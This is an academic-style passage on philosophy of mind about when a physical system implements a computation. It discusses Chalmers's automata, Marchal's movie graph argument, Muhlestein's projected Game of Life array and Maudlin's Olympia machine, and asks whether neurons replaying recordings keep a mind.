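Chalmers then shows that a system can easily meet this demand. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever somebody sets it. Any such object implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input.

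The ring of neurons shows how. Its eight possible states fall into four separate loops, so a dial with four positions will do.

| Dial position | What clock readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on stand for |
|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1], [1, 0, 0] and so on |
| 2 | [1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1], [1, 1, 0] and so on |
| 3 | [0, 0, 0] every time |
| 4 | [1, 1, 1] every time |

Suppose the dial stays at position 1 throughout. If it had instead been at position 2 when the clock read 1, the object would have moved to a state that stands for [0, 1, 1], just as the ring would have. All eight states have counterparts, and every transition is reliable. The clock must never stop, because its last reading would then have no successor, but Chalmers thinks most continuous systems probably contain such a clock. Radioactive decay might supply one, and marks on a rock could serve as a dial, so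 nearly all of Putnam's result is restored.

Chalmers takes this to show that automata without input are the wrong tool for describing a mind. Each of their states has only one possible successor, so their structure is just a few chains of states that end in loops. With inputs, the same state can lead to different successors, and a clock that runs the same way whatever the input cannot reproduce that.

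Even so, inputs solve only part of the problem. If a system records every input it receives, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and someone can again pair those states with whatever the program requires. Chalmers proves that a system with such a record and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that has the same input–output behaviour. For example, a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives would, with a record and a dial, also implement a machine that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

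Putnam concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, since anything that behaved correctly would also have the right internal organisation. Chalmers admits that this is nearly true if functionalism is stated in terms of finite-state automata. On that account, two people who behave alike would have the same mental states, provided they both carried a video camera and a dial.

### States with parts

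Chalmers traces these failures to the use of one label for the state of a whole system, which is why he prefers combinatorial-state automata. In formal terms, the state of such a machine is a list [S₁, …, Sₙ], with optional lists of inputs [I₁, …, Iₖ] and outputs, and each component follows a rule of its own:

Sⱼ(t+1) = Fⱼ(S₁(t), …, Sₙ(t), I₁(t), …, Iₖ(t))

Each output has a rule of the same form. A physical system implements the automaton if it meets a mapping condition and a transition condition.

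The mapping requires the system to divide into n distinct regions, one for each component. A function fⱼ maps each physical state of region j to a value of Sⱼ, and similar functions map the inputs and outputs.

The transition condition applies to every possible combination of component values and formal inputs. If the regions are in physical states that map to those values, and the system receives physical inputs that map to those formal inputs, this must cause each region j to enter a state that fⱼ maps to the value given by Fⱼ. The outputs must also be correct.

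Each added component that can be 0 or 1 doubles the number of total states. Three such components have 2³ = 8 total states, so the table for the ring has eight lines. Each line fixes the next value of three neurons, which makes 24 requirements. Ten components have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 total states and 10,240 requirements. With 300 components there are about 10⁹⁰ total states, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, and a run of a thousand steps can visit at most a thousand of them.

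A working circuit needs only three connections to meet all 24 requirements, because each neuron in the ring depends on only one other. Chalmers allows for this by letting a rule specify only the components relevant to it. A rock has no such connections, so it could meet each requirement only by luck.

The clock and dial also fail the new definition. In the table above, whether A is firing and whether B is firing each depend on both the clock reading and the dial position, so no region of the object belongs to A alone. Chalmers shows that without requiring separate regions, a combinatorial-state automaton would be no harder to implement than the ordinary finite-state automaton with the same total states.

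### Neurons that follow recordings

We can cut the three links in the ring and fit each neuron with an electrode that replays its firing from the single-pulse run. A fires at steps 1, 4 and 7, B at steps 2 and 5, and C at steps 3 and 6. This is a very small version of Zuboff's setup, in which each neuron has its own bath and cartridge.

| Condition | Rock | Clock and dial | Neurons following recordings | Working ring |
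|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the right states on the recorded run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a distinct region for each component | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the right successor for all eight states | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each part responds to the part its rule mentions | No | No | No | Yes |

The isolated neurons meet the mapping condition as well as any brain does. There are three of them in three places, and firing stands for 1 and silence for 0 throughout. But they fail the transition condition almost completely. At step 1 the electrodes are about to make B fire and keep the others silent, so the next state will be [0, 1, 0] whatever anyone does to the neurons in the meantime. In the ring, only [1, 0, 0] leads to [0, 1, 0], so the isolated neurons match just one of the table's eight lines. With ten neurons, they would match one line in 1,024.

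Even that one line is doubtful, because the definition requires the present state to cause the next one, and here the electrodes cause it. The line also does not hold every time the neurons are in its starting state. If somebody silences B at step 2 and makes A fire instead, the neurons are in [1, 0, 0] again, but this time the recording takes them to [0, 0, 1].

No other mapping will help, for the same reason as in the circuit with two sensors. B's rule requires B's firing to vary with A's, but what happens in A's region no longer affects B's region, however we group the physical states within each one.

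Suppose a single clock keeps all the recordings in step. The apparatus then contains a clock, and a scratch on its casing can serve as a dial. It therefore implements the ring, but only in the weak sense in which any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. This doesn't support the claim that the brain's pattern has survived, because the clock and the scratch would implement the ring equally well without the neurons.

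Under the stricter definition, the clock can belong to at most one neuron's region. If it belongs to A's region, B's rule is satisfied, since the clock controls B. But silencing B still has no effect on C, and silencing C has no effect on A. Giving each neuron its own clock does not solve the problem either. Chalmers considers a similar arrangement, in which each of three parts contains its own record of the inputs. He rejects it because the first part would develop the same way whatever the other two did.

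A brain can implement a computation even if it barely responds to the outside world. Chalmers discusses a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. This person receives almost no input and produces no output, but the neurons in their brain would still react if a neighbour fired differently. That is enough for a combinatorial-state automaton, which need not have inputs. The neurons with recordings are disqualified because they lack this internal sensitivity.

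### Would a better criterion let them back in?

Chalmers himself points out one of the worst faults in his definition. Imagine a system with three parts, each of which copies the complete records of all three at every step. Each part would then hold enough information for someone to pair its states with those of any three-part program. The system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks this should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or some test of causal relevance, but leaves the details to others. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, goes further and argues that finite automata of this kind without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to those they were meant to exclude.

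Even if these critics are right that the definition admits too many systems, it does not follow that it admits isolated neurons. Any system that satisfies the definition, however contrived, must have parts that affect one another wherever the program requires it. Chalmers's exploding system meets this requirement because every part is sensitive to every other part.

Shagrir agrees that a rock does not implement anything as complex as a mind, but he thinks a system that does may implement too many computations at once. He describes an electronic gate with two inputs that emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If 1 means "above 5 volts", the gate computes AND, as neuron C did in the circuit with two sensors. If 1 means "above 2.5 volts", the same gate computes OR. Both readings cover every combination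 of inputs, so the gate passes Chalmers's test for AND and for OR.

Shagrir argues that an engineer could combine such gates with others to build a machine that runs two equally complex programs at once on the same voltages. If each program is enough for a mind, the machine has two minds. Another type of gate computes AND on both readings but can be in different states under each. A machine with these gates might have an experience of a red ball in one copy of a mind and an experience of a blue ball in a second copy of the same mind. Shagrir therefore doubts that the right program is enough for a mind. In his companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), he argues that the result also undermines the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical.

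Chalmers grants that one lump of matter could have two minds, and his example is a powerful computer running two AI programs. That seems easier to accept than Shagrir's case, where the two minds share every part and every voltage. But neither accepting nor rejecting Shagrir's case would show that isolated neurons keep their computational structure. If a device that plays back recorded voltages replaced Shagrir's gate, the output would no longer vary with the inputs. AND and OR both require the output to vary, so the device would compute neither, whatever the threshold.

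Other critics attack the mapping between physical and computational states. Matthias Scheutz, whose work Shagrir discusses, argues that even simple systems can count as running very complex programs unless something restricts how people group physical states. He would fix the grouping using an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. Shagrir replies that a functionalist cannot choose the theory because it gives minds to people and not to rocks, since that would be circular. This dispute does not help the case that isolated neurons still implement the brain's computation, because "firing" and "silent" are already standard groupings in physiology. Relaxing Chalmers's rule about separate regions would not help that case either. He considers relaxing it because computers with virtual memory move their data around.

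Causally isolated neurons might count as implementing the brain's computation if there were no limits on the mapping. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under minimal conditions and with completely unconstrained mappings, every neural network implements every algorithm. The result does not obviously extend to neurons with no connections. If it did, almost everything else would count as implementing the computation too, and the neurons' own firing might have little to do with why they counted.

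Egan (2012) objects that Chalmers's standard is too strict, because the computational models that cognitive scientists use typically fail it. She would explain why strange implementations are harmless in terms of how a system uses a computation to exercise a cognitive capacity. A looser standard of this kind still does not help the case for neurons that follow recordings. A circuit that played back one addition could not add any other pair of numbers, so it would be hard to credit it with the capacity to add.

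More recent defences of functionalism reach the same conclusion. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) holds that a computational state is whatever plays a certain causal role in a mechanism, regardless of how an observer labels it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) uses the phrase "trace-replay triviality" for systems with too few counterfactuals, which describes the neurons with recordings well.

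### If the trace is enough

All of this concerns the computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* sets out the counterfactual reply to the rock and then asks, "What then about consciousness?" Someone might agree that the isolated neurons no longer implement the program and still say that the trace is enough for a mind, because a mind depends on what its parts do, whatever they would have done otherwise.

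It is hard to say which physical systems have the trace. If any pairing of states will do, the rock on the windowsill has it, because the seven-minute table provides such a pairing. Counterfactuals can no longer exclude the rock. Opponents of computational theories have noticed this, and Bishop's argument in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) requires only the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of a program over a limited time.

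A defender of the trace can reply that isolated neurons have a much better claim to it than a rock does. One simple rule, that firing means 1, works for every neuron at every moment, whereas the rock needs a table drawn up to fit after running the ring or working out what it would do. Shagrir mentions a proposal by Peter Godfrey-Smith that captures this difference by requiring that each component correspond to an independent part of the system and that the physical states grouped together resemble one another. The rock fails both requirements, neither of which concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. Chalmers doubts that any distinction between natural and unnatural states is objective enough to settle what has a mind. His doubt seems hasty, since physical similarity may come in degrees and still be objective.

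But the proposal also applies to things other than neurons. Three lamps that flash in turn have the same trace as the ring, and a large enough bank of lamps, each on its own timer, could have the same trace as a brain. A defender of the proposal who excludes the lamps because they are not made of nerve cells is no longer a functionalist, since the material now matters. Excluding the lamps because they do not affect one another would also exclude the isolated neurons.

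## A recording projected onto a working circuit

In the cases so far, a recording or a programme replaced severed connections. In two thought experiments, a recording is instead projected as light onto a circuit whose connections still work. Each begins with an optical circuit that supposedly runs a conscious computation. Somebody films the circuit, resets it and projects the film back onto it. Bruno Marchal, a researcher at an artificial-intelligence institute in Brussels, concluded from his version that consciousness does not depend on physical activity. Muhlestein, who drew on Marchal's idea, concluded that computation alone does not explain consciousness.

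### Marchal's film of a dream

Marchal first presented his "movie graph argument" in French in 1988. Twenty years later he set it out in English in three posts to an online discussion group, *MGA 1*, *MGA 2* and *MGA 3*. He assumes a form of computational functionalism on which there is some level of detail at which replacing your parts with functionally correct digital ones would not change your experience. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Marchal (2004) describes this as saying yes to a doctor who offers you a digital brain. He also assumes that consciousness supervenes on the brain's physical activity, and he tries to show that these two assumptions conflict.

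In Marchal's thought experiment, Alice has a digital brain made of logic gates. During a maths exam, gate A breaks and fails to send its signal to gate B, but a particle from a distant explosion happens to trigger B at the right moment. Marchal then supposes that every gate breaks, that a lucky particle makes up for each failure, and that Alice passes the exam. He argues that, on his two assumptions, she was conscious throughout, since a gate responds only to the signals that reach it.

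Jason Resch, a member of the group, asked about a case in which cosmic rays fire unconnected gates, scattered over a field, in the same pattern. Marchal agreed that the field would not be conscious, but said that Alice was different because the rays fixed her neurons "in a genuine way". The difference is hard to see, because once all her gates have failed, only their location distinguishes them from the gates in the field, and Marchal wrote in his next post that location is irrelevant to the computation.

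In that post, a film replaces the luck. Alice is now dreaming, so her brain needs almost no input or output. It is a flat network of gates between two glass plates, with beams of light for wires. A special fluid turns any light that falls on the path between two gates into a beam in the right direction. An experimenter saves the network's state at the start of the dream, then films the network as it runs. When the dream runs again, more and more gates break until none are left, and the projected film supplies the missing signals.

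*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) uses severed links instead of broken gates. In both versions, once A's signal no longer reaches B, the film produces B's signal and B certainly no longer depends on A. But if the film also shines on links that still work, B may stop depending on A before anything has broken.

### Muhlestein's array of lamps

Muhlestein (2012) studies that earlier stage in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*. He imagines emulating the brain of a volunteer called Woody on a huge grid of identical cells, each with a logic unit, a lamp and detectors for light from its eight neighbours. The cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which can carry out any ordinary computation on a large enough grid. At each tick of a shared clock, the logic unit counts the lit neighbours to set the lamp's next state. The lamp is on if there are three, stays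 as it is if there are two, and is off otherwise.

The experimenters ask Woody whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything, while feeding in the signals for the scent of roses. He answers that he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. Any random numbers come from a fixed table, so the experimenters can reset the array and repeat the run exactly. They record the lamps, reset the array and project the recording onto it during the second run. The recording matches the lamps perfectly, and Woody gives the same answer.

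Some of the light projected onto a lit cell scatters into its neighbours' detectors, so the neighbours no longer depend on that cell's lamp. If the lamp failed, they would still register the cell as lit.

The loss is one-sided, because a projector can add light but cannot remove it. If a cell that was dark in the recording lit up, its neighbours would still detect it. Suppose a dark cell has three lit neighbours in the recording, so it should light up next. Its eight neighbours have 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements, and with the film running the cell responds correctly to 194 of them and wrongly to 62. In seven of the 62, one or more of the three recorded neighbours are dark and no others are lit, but the cell still detects three and lights up when it should stay dark. In the other 55, a different set of three is lit, and the cell detects more than three and stays dark when it should light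 up. Muhlestein expects that new inputs would still soon wreck the whole computation, because each error disturbs the surrounding cells.

### Two lights on one cell

Muhlestein adjusts the brightness so that each detector receives the same amount of light whether the projector is on or off, since someone might object that adding light changes the physics. If a detector needs one unit of light, its lamp gives four units when the projector is off. When the projector is on, the lamp gives two and the film gives the other two. The detector measures the light only after the two sources have mixed. Since photons of the same wavelength are identical, Muhlestein says there is no fact about which ones "really" carried the signal.

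Philosophers call this causal overdetermination, in which two causes are both at work and either would have been enough. Suppose cell B lights up one step after it detects light from cell A. With the film running, B would still have lit up if either A's lamp or the film had failed, but not if both had. This is like a version of Hall's bottle example in which both rocks hit the bottle together, instead of Billy's arriving too late to break it.

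Writing F for the film's light, the rule for B has changed from

B(t+1) = A(t)

to

B(t+1) = A(t) OR F(t).

Whenever F is 1, B lights up regardless of what A does. An OR gate in an ordinary circuit also responds to either of two signals, but that behavior is part of the circuit's program, whereas Woody's program doesn't include a projector.

Muhlestein suggests varying the proportions of light from the two sources. The table keeps the total at four units and assumes a perfect detector that responds to one unit or more.

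| Light from A's lamp | Light from the film | B's response if only the lamp fails | B's response if only the film fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Stays dark | Lights up |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | Stays dark | Lights up |
| 2 | 2 | Lights up | Lights up |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | Lights up | Stays dark |
| 0 | 4 | Lights up | Stays dark |

B abruptly stops depending on A when the film's share of the light reaches one unit. A's part in producing the signal, however, shrinks gradually and ends only when its lamp gives no light. Whether consciousness has a sharp cutoff therefore depends on which kind of causation it requires. If it requires dependence, slightly brightening the film could end Woody's experience even though every detector still received the same amount of light. If it requires production, reaching one unit makes no difference to consciousness, and it is unclear how much light the lamps would have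 to contribute.

### Covering more of the array

Muhlestein also considers disconnecting a cell's lamp while the film shines on the cell. The cell's detectors and logic unit still work out the right next state, but the result doesn't reach the lamp, and the cell's neighbours get all their light from the film. If the experimenters then turn off the cell's power, it stops sensing, but its neighbours still receive the same light.

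The choice of which cells the experimenters treat this way matters, as well as the number. Light from a cell reaches only its immediate neighbours, so a closed ring one cell thick can isolate everything inside it. A ring around a block of 100 by 100 cells contains 404 cells. If the experimenters disconnect the lamps of those 404 cells and use the film in their place, they isolate the 10,000 cells inside, which still work normally and affect the cells next to them. The block is then like one of Zuboff's hemispheres with its programmed cartridges. If the experimenters disconnect every lamp in the array, each cell is isolated from all the others. If they turn off all the power, the film is shining on a dead board, as in the last stage of Marchal's story.

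In another of Muhlestein's variations, the cells have no lamps. A cell signals "on" by opening a shutter that lets in outside light, and the projector lights only the cells that were on in the recording. B's signal now needs both the film and A's open shutter, so it is not overdetermined. On the recorded run, every "on" signal still depends on the cell that sends it. However, a cell that was dark in the recording can no longer signal "on", even if it opens its shutter.

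In the discussion of Marchal's posts, Kory Heath described a similar case in software. A computer applies the Life rules to half the cells in a grid and copies the rest from a stored run, and Heath asked what happens to the consciousness of a creature whose brain includes both kinds of cell. Brent Meeker replied that cells on a computer never act on one another directly, because the processor makes all the changes. He saw no reason it should matter whether the processor calculates a state or looks it up, and Marchal agreed. But a calculated cell does depend on its neighbours, through the processor. Changing a neighbour may change the calculated state, but it has no effect on a stored one. The creature's computational structure therefore survives in part, though we can't infer from this whether its experience fades, stops or carries on.

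### Muhlestein's choice

Muhlestein thinks the simplest view is that projecting the film makes no difference to Woody's awareness, because every cell keeps working as before. But the film removes what he calls counterfactual sensitivity, the ability to respond correctly to any valid input. He thinks functionalists will need a non-physical explanation if they say this ends Woody's experience, and will have to count rocks and simple counters as conscious if they stop requiring sensitivity. He accepts neither option and rejects computational functionalism.

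Muhlestein adds an input checker, which turns off the projector if the incoming signals differ from those in the original run. This restores sensitivity to the inputs, although the checker never has to act and has no effect on the cells during the run. Tim Maudlin had earlier made a similar argument about a machine with idle backup parts. The experimenters could even replace the checker with a promise to turn off the projector before changing the inputs. Muhlestein says Woody would then presumably be conscious "to the degree that we keep our promises".

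Both the checker and the promise concern only outside inputs. If somebody disabled one lamp during the run, the inputs would not change, so the projector would stay on and the neighbouring cells would not respond. Chalmers's definition covers internal changes like this, so neither the checker nor the promise restores the computation as he defines it. A better checker would monitor every lamp and, if one changed, turn off the projector before the next reading. B would then depend on A again, through an indirect but physical route. A functionalist would still have to accept that a device that never acts can make a difference to experience.

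Muhlestein also asks how the projected system could detect that it had lost its sensitivity. It could not, but single cells do not detect the overall pattern either, as with the neurons in Zuboff's story. Muhlestein's case is harder to answer when the lamps and the film contribute equally, because the cells are still helping to produce one another's states, so this is not simply a recording.

That also lets functionalists require that the parts actually cause one another's states, instead of requiring correct responses to unused inputs. He passes over this option too quickly. Woody could then be conscious under the half-strength film, but the rock and the film on a dead board would not qualify, because their successive states do not produce one another in the right way.

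Jesse Mazer (2009) proposed something similar in a discussion with Marchal. He would describe each event in a system's history with a proposition, then ask which propositions follow from which others, given the system's laws. In the Game of Life, the states of a cell and its neighbours at one tick determine the cell's state at the next. Under the half-strength film they still determine it, provided the propositions also describe the film's light. On the dead board, the pattern at one tick implies nothing about the next. Mazer's propositions describe only what happened, but the laws also cover cases that never arose, so he has not removed counterfactuals entirely.

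One objection to Muhlestein's argument is that it would also make us doubt that multiplying 6 by 7 is a computation. He replies that the answer is 42 with or without the film, and that the only dispute is whether awareness is present. But a correct answer does not prove that the multiplication took place, because a film of a calculator also displays 42. A functionalist can say that the film disrupts both computations, but must then argue separately about how this affects experience.

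### What follows if a film cannot compute

Marchal then argues that Alice's dream cannot depend on a film projected onto dead glass. He starts from the principle that removing a part makes no difference if the system never uses it. For example, someone who uses only 990 of a computer's 1,000 processors can remove the other ten. He then imagines a hole in the screen. The rest of the image is unaffected, so he thinks the missing piece was not needed. The same goes for a hole in the film, and the holes can grow until no film is left. The dream would then depend on an empty projection, which would be absurd.

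But the ten processors were idle, whereas the missing piece of film was lighting up part of the picture. No other piece depended on it, but someone who thinks the whole pattern matters can say it has lost a part. The holes do show that the pieces of film don't affect one another, which gives a functionalist good reason to deny that the film runs Alice's program.

Marchal's other argument starts from the relativity of motion. Instead of running a film past a lamp, people could lay the frames beside a railway and light each one, so that passengers on a train see a moving picture. The train can be empty, so it is unnecessary, and he thinks the lamps are too. Alice's dream would then depend on a strip of film that does nothing. But the original projection lit particular spots on the glass in a particular order, which no longer happens when the film lies by the track. Someone who thinks this activity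 matters can object at that step.

Suppose Marchal is nevertheless right that the film cannot compute and that Alice is not conscious when it runs. To reject physical supervenience, he needs three further claims:

1. The working circuit is conscious, because it runs the right computation.
2. Two systems with the same physical activity are either both conscious or both not conscious.
3. The working circuit and the film-driven circuit have the same physical activity.

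These claims cannot all be true if Alice is conscious in one circuit and not in the other. Marchal keeps the first and rejects the second. But "physical activity" has two meanings in the argument. If it means only which gates light up and when, the third claim is true, but a functionalist has no reason to accept the second. If it also includes what makes each gate light up, the second claim is much more plausible, but the third is false, because gates trigger one another in one circuit and a projector triggers them in the other.

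Physical supervenience in the usual sense requires only that every mental difference come with some physical difference. Marchal himself points out that the film "lacks causality between its parts", which is a physical difference from the working circuit. A functionalist can therefore use his argument to deny that consciousness supervenes on the trace, but not to deny that it supervenes on the physical world.

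Marchal's reply to Mazer suggests how he would answer. He thinks Maudlin showed that causal structure has no physical role, and says that relying on it would require something magical, such as neurons that know about the absence of other neurons. That is a serious challenge when two systems differ only in parts that stay idle. But the links in Alice's brain were in use during the dream, and cutting them without turning on the projector would have stopped it.

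Marchal holds that consciousness belongs to the abstract computation, whether or not anything physical runs it. Jean-Paul Delahaye, in *Pour la Science* (1998), compares this with a program for finding prime numbers, which exists as a mathematical structure even if nobody has written it. The view also assumes that mathematical objects exist independently of us. Marchal accepts a version of this assumption for arithmetic, but nothing about the film supports it.

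### Standish's many worlds

Standish states the conflict more precisely. He defines physical supervenience as the claim that two machines passing through the same states must have the same experience, and computational supervenience as requiring the same experience only when two programs would also match in every other case. For example, AND and OR give the same result when two registers both contain 1, but different results when only one does. A contributor to *The MGA revisited*, an online discussion of his paper, adds that a person or a projected film could also supply that result. Marchal has found a real conflict under Standish's definition, but what Standish calls physical supervenience is supervenience on the trace.

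Standish also sees a possible weakness in the film's origin. If Alice's experience had been different, the film would have been different too, so the experience is partly tied to the recording. Marchal avoids this problem by asking whether the experience happens at a particular time and place. Showing the film this afternoon does not make the dream happen this afternoon, even though the film carries information about the original dream.

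Standish thinks the conflict disappears if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, because the alternatives to what happened here take place in other branches. In some branches, noise would stop gate A from firing. Gate B would respond to this in the working circuit but not in the film-driven one, so the two circuits would not go through the same states across all branches. If there is only one universe, and it is too limited to run every possible program, Standish thinks we have to give up either computationalism or physical supervenience.

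His conclusion is still close to Marchal's. He argues that many worlds would contain every possible human experience, whatever the underlying hardware, so the hardware could not explain what anyone observes. Physics would have to follow from the properties of computation, and ultimately from arithmetic.

A functionalist can distinguish the two circuits without appealing to other branches, because a severed beam is a physical difference in this branch. Appealing to other branches would also make Alice's dream depend on events that cannot affect her brain. That seems harder to accept than the dream depending on whether her own gates are connected.

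## Maudlin's machine with idle backup parts

In response to Putnam's rock argument, functionalists require that a system running a program would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, accepts this requirement and designs a machine that poses a problem for it. During the relevant run, all the equipment for handling other inputs is idle, so it is hard to see how that equipment could affect any conscious experience. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that this argument does not need Putnam's claim that complex objects run every program. Maudlin assumes that requiring the right counterfactuals does prevent the rock from counting as running every program.

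Maudlin's argument also doesn't rely on the strangeness of the machine's materials. The machine is made of water troughs and clockwork, but he finds it no easier to understand how nerve impulses give rise to a toothache than how pulses of water might. He asks how little a machine can do and still run a given program. He requires a change of state to be a physical change, so one state can't be defined as "sitting on the table from 12:00 to 12:01" and the next as "sitting on the table from 12:01 to 12:02".

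### Klara

Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape is enough for a toothache. Klara is a Turing machine that runs this program, reading and writing symbols as it moves along the tape. Maudlin pictures it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system, though it could be made of anything.

The machine's tape is a row of troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The machine reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling or draining the trough.

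Maudlin then rearranges the troughs, which does not affect the computation as long as Klara has a map of the new layout. He puts them in the order she visits them on the toothache run. If she returns to an address during the run, he gives that address a second trough and joins the two with a pipe so that they fill and empty together. Klara now moves one trough to the right at every step, but she still consults her map and does all her calculations to find out where to go.

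### Olympia

On this run, a much simpler device could do Klara's work. An arm with a hose moves along the row of troughs at a steady pace. The hose fills each trough that Klara would have filled. The builder has left a rod sticking up at each trough she would have drained, and the arm opens the drain by knocking the rod. A barrier diverts the water from each trough whose level she would have left alone.

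A run of four steps is enough to show the design. It uses three addresses, P, Q and R, and visits Q twice.

| Trough, from the left | Address | Water level when the arm arrives | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Full | Drains it |
| 2 | Q | Empty | Fills it |
| 3 | R | Full | Leaves it |
| 4 | Q again | Full, through the pipe from trough 2 | Drains it |

The arm changes the tape just as Klara would have, and its four positions could stand for her four states. But it never reads the water, so it would have made the same movements if P had started empty, whatever Klara's program required. Maudlin says that if the arm computes anything, it computes a constant function, which gives the same answer for every input.

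To supply what is missing, Maudlin adds a float to each trough. A latch holds the float at the water level expected when the arm arrives, and opens as the arm passes. If the water is at that level, the float stays where it is. If not, the float rises or falls and pulls a chain.

A complete copy of Klara sits at the other end of the chain, set to the state she would have been in at that step. A wooden block between her gears keeps her still. When the chain pulls the block out, she starts running from the point where the arm would have gone wrong, and another chain stops the arm. The four-step run therefore needs five copies of Klara, one for each step and one to take over if the arm reaches the end of the row.

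The whole assembly is called Olympia. When a copy of Klara is running, Olympia is in the same state as that copy. When only the arm is moving, Olympia is in the state Klara would have been in at the trough the arm has reached.

The three addresses can each start full or empty, which gives eight possible tapes. On one of them, the arm does everything. The first copy of Klara takes over on the four tapes where P is wrong, the second on the two where P is right and Q is wrong, and the third on the one where only R is wrong. Olympia therefore follows the program on all eight tapes. The fourth copy is there in case something disturbs Q partway through.

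### The three premises

Maudlin argues that a computational theory of consciousness needs three claims that cannot all be true. Applied to the toothache, they are:

1. Sufficiency: any system that runs the right program on the right tape has the toothache while it does so.
2. Necessity: a system can have the toothache only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. Supervenience: two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it. Adding an inert object that never interacts with a system therefore changes nothing.

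When Olympia runs on the expected tape, the arm moves, the latches open, and every copy of Klara stays still. Olympia is running the program, so by the first premise it has a toothache.

Before a second run, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, where it touches nothing. If a chain now pulled out a wooden block, the gears would turn slightly and jam on the metal. Olympia can no longer process any other tape, so she no longer implements the program, only the arm's constant function. By the second premise, she has no toothache. But the arm and the water move exactly as they did before, and no float moves in either run. By the third premise, her experience must be the same in both runs.

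In another version, the chains slowly rust. At some point they become so weak that they would snap before pulling out the blocks. Nothing else distinguishes that moment, yet a computational theory implies that Olympia's toothache ends then.

One possible objection is that the physical activity did differ, because different things would have happened on other tapes. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball table. Removing a few pins that the ball never goes near means that a different launch would end differently, but the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons, so a physicist would not say that it had gone through a different process.

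The second premise is easier to give up than Maudlin suggests, because computational functionalism treats the right program as sufficient for a mind but not necessary. Maudlin thinks dropping the premise would leave the theory with little substance, and he has a point. If an arm sweeping along a row of troughs can have a toothache, there is little reason to think Klara's elaborate program was responsible for hers.

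Chalmers's definition of implementation suggests another reply to Maudlin's argument. It requires a separate region for each component of the program's state, but while the arm is moving, its position has to stand for all of Klara's components at once, much as the clock reading did for the rock. A builder could meet this requirement by giving each component its own arm, with floats that sense the positions of the other arms, and adding more copies of Klara in reserve. The machine would be far bigger, but the extra parts would be just as idle.

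### The opposite of cutting a link

Maudlin applies the argument to brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a person's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firing in both. Between the periods, one synapse (a junction between neurons) was severed, but it played no part in the activity either time. From the recordings, the researchers would infer that the person had the same experience twice. On a computational theory, however, the person might have been conscious only during the first period, because the brain would now respond differently to some inputs.

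A functionalist can partly answer this objection, since more than one program can fill the role of pain and a change that small probably leaves the role filled. The reply weakens as the number of severed synapses grows.

In Zuboff's baths, by contrast, somebody isolates the neurons by replacing links that were carrying signals with recordings, which changes what makes each neuron fire. In Olympia, adding or removing the idle parts changes the counterfactual dependence, but whatever produced each step before still produces it.

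| Change | Were the altered parts active during the run? | What produces each step | Responses to other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a brain's links and playing recordings | Yes | Recordings instead of neighbouring neurons | Lost |
| Jamming Olympia's copies of Klara | No | The arm, as before | Lost |
| Severing a synapse that carried no signal | No | Neighbouring neurons, as before | Slightly changed |

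Maudlin discusses Zuboff's story in a footnote and agrees that the cartridges destroy the program, because a neuron's identity within a functional pattern comes from its causal role and the scattered neurons no longer have one. In his view, Zuboff's case could support a computational approach, since computational structure is a better guide than neural firing alone. Olympia is meant to show that computational structure is still inadequate because it leaves out the active causal connections.

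Maudlin's third premise therefore does not support the idea that experience continues when neurons are isolated. It applies to systems with the same physical activity, and neurons that signal to one another differ in activity from neurons that only receive recordings. The example of the two matching recordings of a brain is less restrictive. If identical firing were always enough to infer identical experience, the inference would also apply to neurons in separate baths. Maudlin can avoid this by restricting the inference to brains that still have the connections that were in use.

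Maudlin has no objection to silicon neurons, or to tanks of water that send pulses to one another, because in those systems one part still acts on the next. He objects to dropping the causal process and keeping only facts about what the system would have done in other circumstances. Functionalists, he argues, originally wanted to know how a system produces its behaviour, and Olympia's idle machinery produces none of it.

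### Hardcastle on multiplying

Hardcastle replied in *Conscious Computations* (1993) that the same reasoning would rule out a computational theory of multiplication. A machine of tanks and hoses, for example, could multiply any two numbers, with the water level in each tank standing for a number. If every multiplication it receives one day includes a zero, it only drains tanks, and the equipment for other multiplications stands idle. Without that equipment the machine would not be a multiplier, even though its activity that day would be the same, but nobody concludes from this that machines cannot multiply.

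She argues that Maudlin confuses a program with the particular computations that occur when a system runs it. Computing one product supervenes on what the machine is doing at the time, but running a multiplication program also depends on how the machine would handle problems it is never given. She draws the same distinction for minds. Being in a conscious state depends on current activity, while being a conscious system also requires the capacity to enter other states given other inputs.

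On this view, Olympia's arm has the toothache even without the copies of Klara, though it is not a conscious system. Hardcastle accepts the implication that if the wind blew the leaves in her garden into a configuration that matched her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly instantiate the experience that went with that state.

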